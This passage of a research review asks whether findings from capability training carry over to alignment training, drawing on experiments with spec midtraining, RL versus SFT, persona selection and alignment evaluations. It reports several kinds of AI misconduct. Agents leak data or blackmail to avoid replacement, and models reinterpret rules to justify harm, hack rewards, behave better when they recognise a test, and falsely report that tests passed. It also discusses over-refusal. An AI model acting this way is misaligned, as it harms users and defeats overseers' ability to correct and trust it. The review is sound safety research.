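Researchers trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on documents about different Model Specs. Both specs contained the same cheese preferences, but one justified them by the value of affordable products and the other by support for America. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

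The more practical test gave agents that learn they may be replaced a chance to leak data or cause other harm to avoid replacement. The spec discussed this kind of motive directly, explaining how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drawing on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple single-turn conversations, while the test involved long tasks with tools.

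| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec midtraining, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining also cut the fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and on whether the examples included reasoning. The midtraining itself used 41 million tokens, so the total saving was smaller. The advantage also shrank as fine-tuning data grew. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment with or without midtraining. Midtraining may add little once fine-tuning data is plentiful, or the test may have become too easy to show a difference.

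When the spec only listed rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Splitting the rules into more detailed ones reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2%.

### Small amounts of conflicting data

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated both experiments. For the cheese experiment, they used six models and asked whether midtraining and fine-tuning achieved more together than the sum of their separate effects. If T is the strength of the value a model shows, that extra effect is:

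T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(midtraining only) + T(neither)

Of the twelve results (six models by two values), six were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five could not be distinguished from zero. The Llama model showed the strongest effect for pro-American values and none for affordability.

The result on agents held up better. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning again brought misalignment in Qwen2.5 down to 6%. The researchers then replaced some of the fine-tuning responses with ones that violated the spec. With 2% of responses replaced, misalignment rose to 31%, still well below the 65% without midtraining. With 20% replaced, it was back at 67%, the level before any alignment training. Qwen3 was less sensitive, and its misalignment returned to the original level only when 80% of responses were replaced.

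In a further experiment, the researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. A clerk could follow a charter, which distributes work by set rules, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the two later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing only 164 of the fine-tuning examples to favour the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%.

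That is less surprising than it sounds, because only the 164 examples gave any information about which motive was right. The other 98% gave none. The Qwen result is more worrying for developers, because a few bad examples did considerable harm even though the other 98% supported the spec.

The change would also have been hard to notice in conversation. When asked, the model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time gave similarly accurate answers about its rules and endorsed those rules about equally often.

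Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining can teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates. The fine-tuning examples, which now favoured the charter, used only five of the charter's seven clauses. Compared with a control model, midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in a Gemma model with 27 billion weights. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents showing those two clauses in use with general descriptions. Midtraining for capability has a similar limit, since RL in the arithmetic experiment could build on a skill the model had practised a little but not on one it had hardly seen.

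### Why the midtraining experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so none of them can establish why the method worked in some cases and not others.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Stories of AI systems making choices | The same kind of stories | Discussions of a spec and its reasons |
| Later alignment training | General safety examples | None | Examples that follow the spec |
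| Model size | 6.9 billion weights | Similar to o4-mini | 8 and 32 billion weights |
| RL afterwards | None | Mathematics, coding and other reasoning | None |
| Tests | Two-choice questions | Two-choice questions, chat and agents | Preferences and agents |
| Effect at the end | Large | Clear only near the documents | Large |

The findings conflict less when compared on the same kind of test. Like Tice and colleagues, OpenAI found an effect on two-choice questions. OpenAI's effect faded in tests of agents, which Tice and colleagues never ran, so their large improvement might have faded there too.

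This doesn't explain why spec midtraining improved agents' behaviour. The most plausible reason is the later alignment training. Li and colleagues found that midtraining and fine-tuning each did far less alone than together. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its model was trained on text about aligned AI but never trained to act on it. The content of the documents may also matter. The spec dealt with self-preservation, which the agent tests also targeted, so only the format of the tests was unfamiliar.

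RL could also have weakened the effect. In the shipping experiment, after SFT on ambiguous decisions, a Gemma model that had read about the charter was 34 percentage points more likely to follow it than a control model. When the researchers instead used RL on the same kind of decisions, without letting the model reason first, the difference was only 8 points. A version that did reason sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. But the advantage from Anthropic's document training in *Teaching Claude Why* lasted through RL that rewarded harmlessness, so RL doesn't always have this effect.

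Model size seems a less likely explanation. The charter documents had a strong effect on a model with 110 billion weights but no effect on the study's smallest model, which had 4 billion. A useful next experiment would train OpenAI's model on either stories or discussions of a spec, with and without matching safety examples afterwards, and keep the RL and tests the same.

### Whether RL generalises better than SFT

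The belief that RL generalises better comes largely from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). They trained a Llama model with 11 billion weights on two tasks, then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic on four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

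| Task with changed rules, text version | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game solved | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Correct navigation steps | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

The collapse in navigation suggests that SFT had taught the model to produce compass directions regardless of the instructions. The RL runs still began with some SFT to make the model answer in a consistent format.

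Later studies attribute SFT's weak generalisation more to the training data than to the method. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin and Zhang (2025) tested the same card game and a box-pushing puzzle. SFT matched or beat RL on both when its training examples had varied instructions and included written reasoning.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that the usual comparison gives RL more data. In their experiments, RL used eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while ordinary SFT used one correct solution. RL raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on reasoning outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on about 15,000 solutions did worse. SFT did about as well as RL when it used the same number of attempts, about 138,000, even though most were wrong. It did better than RL when the attempts came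 from the right mixture of sources. But nine-tenths of that mixture came from a model already trained with RL, so the SFT data partly reflected what that model had learned through RL.

The length of training also matters. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a Qwen base model with 14 billion weights on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, its other abilities had improved little or got worse. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on coding and from 44.1% to 63.3% on difficult science questions.

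The same training made the model less safe. It began to justify harmful requests in its reasoning and then answer them, for example by reasoning that the answer was for educational purposes. Safety fell much less when the researchers removed the reasoning from the training solutions. A habit of working through obstacles carried over from mathematics to coding, and apparently to refusals, so a method that generalises well can spread bad behaviour as well as good.

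### Rewarding beneficial traits

The best evidence that RL for alignment can generalise comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues. Their conversations combine fifteen traits with twelve subject areas. In one, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes. This would require installing new firmware while most of the robots are working. The grader rewards an honest statement of the remaining risk and a cautious plan, such as updating only a few charging robots that the visitors will see.

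When such conversations made up 5% of the RL data, the average gain over the 53 evaluations was 9.1 percentage points. The model improved on 44 of them, and 30 of those improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. It improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used data from real users, but the average gain there was only 3.6 points, so artificial tests may overstate the benefit in ordinary use.

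The researchers then restricted the 5% to conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. A model trained without any health or science conversations also did better on tests of health advice.

Refusing more often does not seem to fully explain the model's improvement. With the full set of traits, its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

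The trained model was also harder to prompt into giving bad answers. A prompt telling it to act as a careless medical adviser lowered its average score on health questions by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the baseline. A prompt asking for careful advice helped both models about equally, so the training had not made the model unresponsive to instructions in general.

Some of the difference between the models may be due to chance. The trained model also scored 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test, although the added conversations didn't teach programming. The reported error bars cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. Repeating the training would show how much two models trained the same way can differ.

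These experiments compare RL runs with each other, so they show that alignment training with RL can generalise, but not that it generalises better than SFT would have. SFT has also produced broad improvements, in spec midtraining and in Anthropic's training on ethical advice, and in each case the content of the data mattered a great deal. That resembles the later findings on capability. A fair comparison would use the same conversations and grader for both methods, and give SFT as many sampled responses as RL, as Hou, Zhang and colleagues did for mathematics.

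### Character in new settings and under new rewards

Character training, which teaches a model a consistent personality, can lose some of its effect when the format changes. Small open models trained with DPO and SFT on chat data to adopt a persona, such as a sarcastic or loving one, express it less clearly in emails they write as agents. A classifier that reliably recognises these personas in chat is much less accurate on the emails, though still better than chance.

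This seems to contradict the broad effects of rewarding beneficial traits, but the two cases differ in more than the training method. The models in the email test had only about 4 to 8 billion weights, and most of the personas were styles rather than values. A person might also tone down their sarcasm in a business email without becoming a different person. Honesty should not depend on the format, so a similar test of honesty would be more informative.

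Later rewards can also work against a model's character. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a short constitution to an open 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model through documents, SFT and RL. They then applied further RL that rewarded breaking the constitution's rules. The model still learned the misconduct, though some of the earlier training survived. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference, although it had clearly helped in spec midtraining. However, spec midtraining had not been tested against RL that rewarded the opposite behaviour, and the reasons in this constitution were unusual because they derived rules such as honesty from American interests.

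## The inference from capability to alignment, premise by premise

People who expect a finding about capability training to hold for alignment training rarely spell out why. Their reasoning usually has this form:

1. Both kinds of training use the same networks, optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights) and losses.
2. The finding depends on these and not on what the model is learning.
3. Researchers can measure success equally well on both sides.
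4. The new case lies within the range where researchers tested the finding.

Therefore the finding carries over.

For example, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in RL on mathematics. A developer who expects the same when training a model to be honest assumes that honesty requires changing the weights in no more directions than mathematics did (premise 2), that a test of honesty is as informative as an answer key (premise 3), and that the model and tasks resemble those in the original experiment (premise 4).

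### The case for the inference

The best defence of the inference starts from how training works. In SFT, the loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to each token of the response. It is calculated the same way for an example about values, such as a refusal, as for a proof. A regularity in how networks learn should therefore appear in both capability and alignment training unless there is a specific reason for it not to.

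The inference has also been correct several times. The loss of reward models fell as a power law on some tests, as pretraining loss does. Rank-1 LoRA taught models to refuse harmful requests, and a small amount of carefully written data worked better than a larger amount of mediocre data.

The premises don't have to be certain either. Suppose premise 1 is true and each of the other three holds 80% of the time, independently. All four then hold in 51% of cases, and the finding may carry over in some of the remaining cases for other reasons. Those odds would justify trying the borrowed method first, but not releasing a model without checking that the method had worked.

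### Premise 1: the same networks, optimisers and losses

This premise is mostly true, even for the parts of alignment training that seem furthest from mathematics. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes how a developer can give a model a personality. The developer writes down traits. The model then generates queries for which those traits matter, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they show the traits. Apart from the queries, this closely resembles constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method that uses written principles to make a model less harmful. A developer could make a model explain mathematics more clearly with the same process by changing only the traits.

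The premise is weakest for RL, where the same algorithm can learn from a program's checks or from a reward model. In the ByteDance experiments, scores kept rising with a program's checks but eventually fell with a reward model that had no correct answer to compare against. Capability and alignment training may therefore use the same algorithm but learn from signals of different quality.

### Premise 2: a finding that doesn't depend on what the model learns

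Some findings clearly meet this condition. LoRA saves memory and almost a third of the computation whether the examples teach chemistry or tact.

Other findings depend on what the training data contain, according to the explanations given for them. Thinking Machines explained the success of rank-1 LoRA by how little information the rewards contained, so the result should carry over only to alignment data that also contain little information. The number of examples a model needs likewise depends on what it can already do.

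The reward itself also matters, since the alignment gains Jagadeesh and colleagues achieved disappeared when they rewarded general helpfulness instead.

A more fundamental objection is that abilities generalise differently from values. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicted that an AI system would eventually become able to master fields far beyond its training, but that its good behaviour would not extend that far. Byrnes's review of the debate that followed, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who explained the difference by saying that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs but not at wrong goals.

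### Why flawed abilities may correct themselves when flawed values don't

One reason to expect this difference is that almost any training task, even a badly designed one, rewards general ability. If a developer means to train a model on weather records but loads Spanish Wikipedia instead, the model will know less about the weather than planned, but more Spanish and more facts. Similarly, a model that cheats on a coding task still has to program well enough to find the flaw in the tests.

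Mistakes in alignment training are harder to recover from than mistakes in capability training. If the people rating answers prefer agreeable ones to sincere ones, the model learns to be agreeable, and further training on their ratings strengthens the wrong trait. Even accurate ratings might not select for the intended values. A model that cared about people might spend some effort considering whether a task was worth doing, and so score slightly lower than one that cared only about finishing it.

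Models also tend to correct flaws in their abilities after training. Suppose a model has learned from flawed data that the answers to logarithm problems almost always begin with 2. Asked for the natural logarithm of 50, which is about 3.91, it writes 2.91. If it checks the answer by raising e to the power of 2.91, it gets about 18 instead of 50. If it doesn't check, the error may show up later, when a simulation of a bridge in a storm gives absurd results. Either way, a model with the goal of making the simulation work has a reason to find the mistake and rely less on the habit in future, even if nobody else knows the habit exists.

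Suppose a developer wants to teach a model to be kind, but the training data also reward flattery. The model learns to do things that seem kind and also to make people depend on it. Later it examines its own behaviour and notices that it encourages dependence. Unlike an error in arithmetic or engineering, this tendency doesn't produce a wrong answer or a collapsed bridge that would expose it as a flaw. Whether the model tries to change depends on its existing values, which include the flaw. It might give up the tendency, but it might instead give up the kindness, or merge the two into something the developer never intended.

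The model could also want to have whatever values its developer intended, and would then report the problem. But training would first have to instil that wish accurately enough for it to prevail over its other wishes.

This argument seems right about a model that nobody supervises. It is weaker for current practice, because developers supervise their models and can retrain one that flatters people. If someone notices the flattery, the developer can correct it, as reality corrects mistakes about logarithms.

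The argument also overstates how reliable capabilities are. The same RL on mathematics improved one model's performance on many other tasks and worsened another's. Many useful abilities cannot be checked quickly either. Byrnes points out that software can conclusively verify a formal proof, but nothing comparable exists for macroeconomics, law or running a business. People still make progress in such fields, partly through what he calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together. The important distinction may therefore be between what is easy and what is hard to check, with values among the hardest.

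Discernment might help with values too. A model that cares about honesty may catch itself flattering someone and notice the inconsistency. But it can resolve that inconsistency by caring less about honesty, whereas a model that wrongly gives 2.91 as the logarithm of 50 can correct the error only by changing its answer.

### The analogy with evolution

Soares and Yudkowsky support their view with human history. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them drives such as hunger and sexual desire rather than a concern for descendants as such. When people later became able to change their surroundings, their abilities carried over to rockets and medicine, but their behaviour drifted away from what selection had favoured, most obviously when they invented contraception.

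Byrnes accepts the general worry but thinks evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed conclusions. He instead imagines a designer who gave early humans a set of drives, tested them in Africa 100,000 years ago and comes back today. She would recognise people's liking for sweet food but might be surprised by ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress appetite. She learned little about these from her tests because people created them themselves.

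Others, including Katja Grace and Jacob Cannell, reply that people still have children and mostly want them, so the designer should be fairly satisfied. The disagreement is partly about how much drift counts as failure, a question that history cannot settle.

### The case that alignment generalises further

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite. His main point is that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof usually takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Byrnes, summarising this side, offers his own example that he has no idea how to make a devastating plague but is firmly against making one. If a model's values work the same way, they could apply to actions far beyond its current abilities.

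Millidge also notes that a reward model is often a small addition to a language model, which suggests that judging is easier to learn. Language models pick up a good understanding of human values from pretraining because people write so much about values. A model that is unsure whether something is good can also assume it is bad and avoid it, but there is no similarly simple remedy for being unsure how to achieve a goal.

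Over-optimisation shows that a reward model can score ordinary responses accurately and still fail on responses optimised to score highly. Millidge acknowledges this risk when a model optimises directly against a weaker reward model. Safety training can also make models too cautious, so that they refuse harmless requests.

The larger gap is between understanding values and acting on them. The AI shipping clerks, for example, endorsed their charter about equally often whether or not they followed it. Millidge gives good reasons to expect that capable models will know what people want, but he says he doesn't fully understand how training instils values in a system that acts partly on learned habit.

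Byrnes attributes part of the disagreement to how much independence each side imagines for the AI. If people review each step, they can say what they think of every new option, and knowing their preferences helps a lot. If an AI system works alone for months and keeps discovering new options, its values have to guide it well in situations nobody has considered. Byrnes expects more of the second case and is mostly pessimistic.

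### Learning a whole character at once

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, because predicting a story or a forum discussion requires a sense of who is speaking. On this account, later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Both sides so far have instead treated values as something a model learns separately from its other behaviour.

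On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If it gives response y to prompt x, the model becomes more inclined to portray the sort of character who would say y in that situation. One way to make this precise is Bayes' rule:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

Suppose the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being careful and 1% to it being malicious. A malicious Assistant would insert a security flaw into its code half the time, and a careful one 1% of the time. After one example of flawed code, the probability of a malicious Assistant rises to 34%, and after two it reaches 96%. Real training changes a model far more gradually, and there are many more than two possible characters, but this kind of update is the proposed reason that training on insecure code can lead to hostile answers about unrelated subjects.

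If the prompt instead asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, both characters would write it equally often. The example then gives no evidence about which one the Assistant is, and the probability stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the prompts explicitly requested it.

This is a serious problem for premise 2. The network, optimiser, loss and code were the same, and the models could learn to write the same flaws, but changing the prompt changed how training affected their general behaviour. A finding about how well models learn to program would not have shown this difference.

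The effect extends beyond good and bad conduct. Training a model to use archaic names for birds made it more likely to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. Documents can have similar effects even when they contain no examples of the behaviour. A model trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German responded in German when told to act as Pangolin.

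A common remedy for forgetting in capability training is to mix in some of the earlier data, but this works unevenly for alignment. Safety examples restored a model's resistance to jailbreaks after training on chemistry lessons had weakened it. However, *Selective Generalization* (2025) found a consistent trade-off between capabilities and alignment, which adding alignment data to the mix did not solve. The persona account may explain the difference, though nobody has tested this directly. Deceptive or careless answers imply much more about a character than chemistry lessons do, so their effect might be harder to offset.

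### What each account predicts

| Account | Good training in one area | A flaw that training leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities generalise further | Spreads less reliably than a skill would | Remains until people find and correct it |
| Alignment generalises further | Spreads at least as far as a skill would | Matters less, because the model can still judge outcomes or ask |
| Models learn a whole character | Spreads to whatever the same character would do | Spreads too, if it suggests a bad character |

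The finding that RL on health conversations reduced cheating on coding tasks fits the last two accounts better than the first. Emergent misalignment fits the persona account best, since training on code does not directly teach a model to be hostile. But in many emergent misalignment experiments, only a few per cent of answers were misaligned, so training did not simply replace one character with another.

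The first account better explains the failures that Lynch and colleagues found in simulated workplaces, where the models' values carried over to new situations but in a different form from the one the developer had written down.

None of these experiments tests the situation that most worries Soares and Byrnes, in which an AI system works for a long time without supervision and changes its own options. The first account could therefore be right about later models even if it is wrong about current ones. For premise 2, it is enough that generalisation depends on what the model learns according to all three accounts.

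### Premise 3: measuring success equally well

A proof checker examines each step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. A proof that passes is correct, whether the model found it by insight or by luck.

Safety tests are different because the reason for a good result matters. Suppose a model has the chance to blackmail an engineer and doesn't. An aversion to blackmail could explain this, but so could training on similar scenarios, recognising the test, or missing the compromising email. Only the aversion makes the model likely to behave well elsewhere.

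Capability tests can mislead too, for instance when a model has memorised the answers. A researcher can check for this by writing new questions, which a model that only memorised the old answers will fail. Writing a new safety scenario helps less if the model recognises that it is also a test.

Human judgement can partly replace a checker, but it becomes less reliable as AI systems grow more capable. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what the evaluator believes the system did. Suppose a coding agent wrongly reports in its summary that all the tests passed, and someone approves the work after reading it. The approval is evidence that this person wants working code, but not that the agent wrote any. A developer who knows what the person saw can interpret the approval correctly.

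### How closely alignment evaluations agree

If alignment were one quantity, as general ability roughly seems to be, different tests of it should rank models in much the same order. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, and 33 evaluations of deception, reward hacking, sycophancy, factual accuracy and other behaviour. For each pair of evaluations, they calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

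The average correlation between evaluations was 0.107. If scores follow a normal distribution, two evaluations with that correlation agree on which of two models is better about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. When the scores were randomly shuffled 10,000 times, the average almost always fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far too weak for one evaluation to replace another.

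Agreement between tests varied widely around the average. Two tests of sycophancy agreed strongly, as did two tests of whether a model admits that it lacks information, but two tests of reward hacking did not.

The researchers also looked for a common factor using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This first component explained 28.2% of the variation. With 13 models there can be at most 12 components, so the average component explains about 8%, and the largest component in shuffled data usually explained between 15% and 21%. The common factor is therefore stronger than chance would produce, but it leaves more than 70% of the variation unexplained.

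Scores on capability benchmarks correlate with one another much more strongly than scores on alignment benchmarks do. A model that does well on science questions usually does well at mathematics and coding too, so researchers can summarise general capability in one score without losing much information. A capability finding on one benchmark is therefore a reasonable guide to others, while a finding about refusals is a much weaker guide to deception.

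Some of the agreement between alignment evaluations could come from capability. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues averaged each model's results on science, mathematics and software engineering, and removed the part of each alignment score that this average predicted. The mean correlation fell to 0.063, but the share explained by the first component hardly changed, at 28.8%. A common factor built from all the evaluations except one also predicted the order of models on the one left out, with an average correlation of 0.288, or 0.165 after correcting for capability.

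So alignment has some common structure that isn't just capability, which mildly supports the persona account. But if one character determined all of a model's conduct, the correlations should be much higher. The evidence is also limited to 13 related models from one company. Other developers' models might differ from each other in more consistent or less consistent ways.

The score for the beneficial traits predicted results on the other evaluations better than most evaluations did. Its correlation with the others averaged 0.25, and was as high as 0.85 for factual accuracy and 0.84 for one deception benchmark. By the same calculation as before, a correlation of 0.85 means that two evaluations rank two models in the same order about 83% of the time.

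### Capability that looks like safety, and the reverse

Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a developer could train a larger model and report a higher safety score without learning anything new about safety. *Safetywashing* is named for the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety.

The opposite mistake also happens. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on harmless tasks such as school mathematics and multiple-choice science. They then asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions and used an automated judge, Llama Guard, to assess the answers.

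After training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, models sometimes answered the unsafe questions in the same format, with a single letter or word. Such replies can't help anyone do harm, but the judge labelled many of them unsafe. As a Qwen model's answers became less coherent, they appeared more harmful. Training on science questions had damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation, but a researcher who looked only at the judge's scores would have concluded that it had damaged the model's safety.

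Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose choosing the training settings by how well the model learns its task, and only then measuring safety. Otherwise each research group picks its own learning rate, rank and length of training, which makes the safety results hard to compare. These choices can reverse a conclusion. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and less common after that. The models were usually best at their task after the fifth and last pass, by which point both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. A group that stopped training early would have reported that ordinary fine-tuning makes these models less safe.

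The results also depended on the judge. A second judge, which assessed whether the model had complied with a request instead of whether its answer was harmful, led to different conclusions about the same models.

This proposal would prevent some errors, but it relies on tasks whose answers a program can check. The team had no standard measure of success for its dataset of general instructions. A developer who trains a model to be honest has the same problem, because they have no separate accuracy score to use when choosing the settings.

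The choice of measure can change the apparent effect of training, even within one careful study. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested their models on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Training on beneficial traits raised the score on questions that neither model refused from 0.145 to 0.364, but the rate of misconduct barely changed, falling from 49.7% to 47.3%. In tests of scheming, the rate of misconduct fell from 68.0% to 39.4%, but the scores on questions that neither model refused were almost identical.

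### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when researchers are testing it may behave better during tests than in ordinary use. Direct evidence that this awareness can affect behavior comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began to blackmail when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

A model can also acquire such a habit just by being trained on text about it. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. The documents made a false claim about a trivial behavior, but accurate descriptions of how models behave in safety tests could have a similar effect if they end up in training data.

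Some well-known tests are probably easy to recognise as tests because they are so dramatic. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". A vivid scenario can show that a behaviour is possible, but it is a poor way to estimate how common the behaviour is or how much a training method has reduced it.

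One remedy is to use prompts from real conversations, which contain none of the signs of an artificial test. Beneficial-trait training raised scores by an average of 3.6 percentage points on evaluations that used such prompts, compared with about 11.5 on the rest. Models recognising the artificial tests could explain part of that difference. The behaviours tested could also contribute, since real users seldom give a model an opportunity to scheme.

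Jagadeesh and colleagues also considered whether their training had taught the model to hide misconduct. They had a second model monitor the first model's reasoning for signs of wrongdoing. They scored the monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it caught by the share of innocent cases it cleared, so a monitor that gets 90% of both right scores 0.81. In the tests of scheming, the score rose from 0.740 to 0.907 after training on beneficial traits, so the remaining misconduct had become easier to detect. This is somewhat reassuring, but a monitor can't catch what a model leaves out of its written reasoning.

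### Premise 4: a new case within the tested range

Most alignment results come from a few small models, and extrapolating from them can underestimate the effort a large model needs. The work on grounding safety in capability used models no larger than 8 billion parameters, as did many of the experiments on LoRA and on how easily models revert.

A change in the type of task can matter as much as a change in size. Most safety training has used conversations, while developers increasingly deploy models as agents that run code, send messages and work for hours. Claude Sonnet 4 is an example of the risk, since it misbehaved in tests with tools after safety training that consisted mostly of chat. A chatbot that flatters a user produces one bad answer, but an agent with the same fault might tell its manager that a project is going well and then make many further decisions on that basis.

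Rare failures also matter more with agents, because agents take so many actions. If a model misbehaves in one situation out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 situations will miss the problem about 90% of the time, yet an agent that meets a million situations will misbehave about 100 times. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, in which Claude developed training methods to correct misaligned behaviour, mentions that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to cover. Anthropic also describes its automated audits as only proxies for real-world misalignment, and did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive RL on other tasks.

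The range also keeps moving. Burget, in a reply to Byrnes, argues that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, methods that work on one should usually work on the next. This reasonably defends premise 4 for a single step. But if capability can be measured this way, eight steps of 10% more than double it, and 25 steps multiply it by more than ten. The defence therefore works only if developers retest their methods at each step, using tests that can still detect failure.

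Byrnes doubts that gradual progress would be enough, because a sufficiently capable system changes its own situation. An AI that runs a company has to keep finding new products, markets and technologies, so nobody can list its choices in advance. Its developers would have tested its values only on the options that existed beforehand.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* offers a partial answer. It argues that a model's motives only have to produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, which are those that give it a chance to act against its developers. Developers have some control over these inputs. They can withhold access to a bank account or require approval before an agent copies files, which keeps the model closer to the range they have tested. But a model could still pretend to be aligned, or respect every specific prohibition and find a harmful route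 that nobody thought to forbid.

The most distant extrapolation is from language models to whatever follows them. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* points out that future AI systems may not use language models at all. Premise 1 would then fail along with premise 4. Findings about optimisation in general, such as the tendency of an imperfect reward to fail under strong optimisation, would be the most likely to still apply. Researchers would have to redo the work on which layers control refusal, or how many documents give a model a better character.
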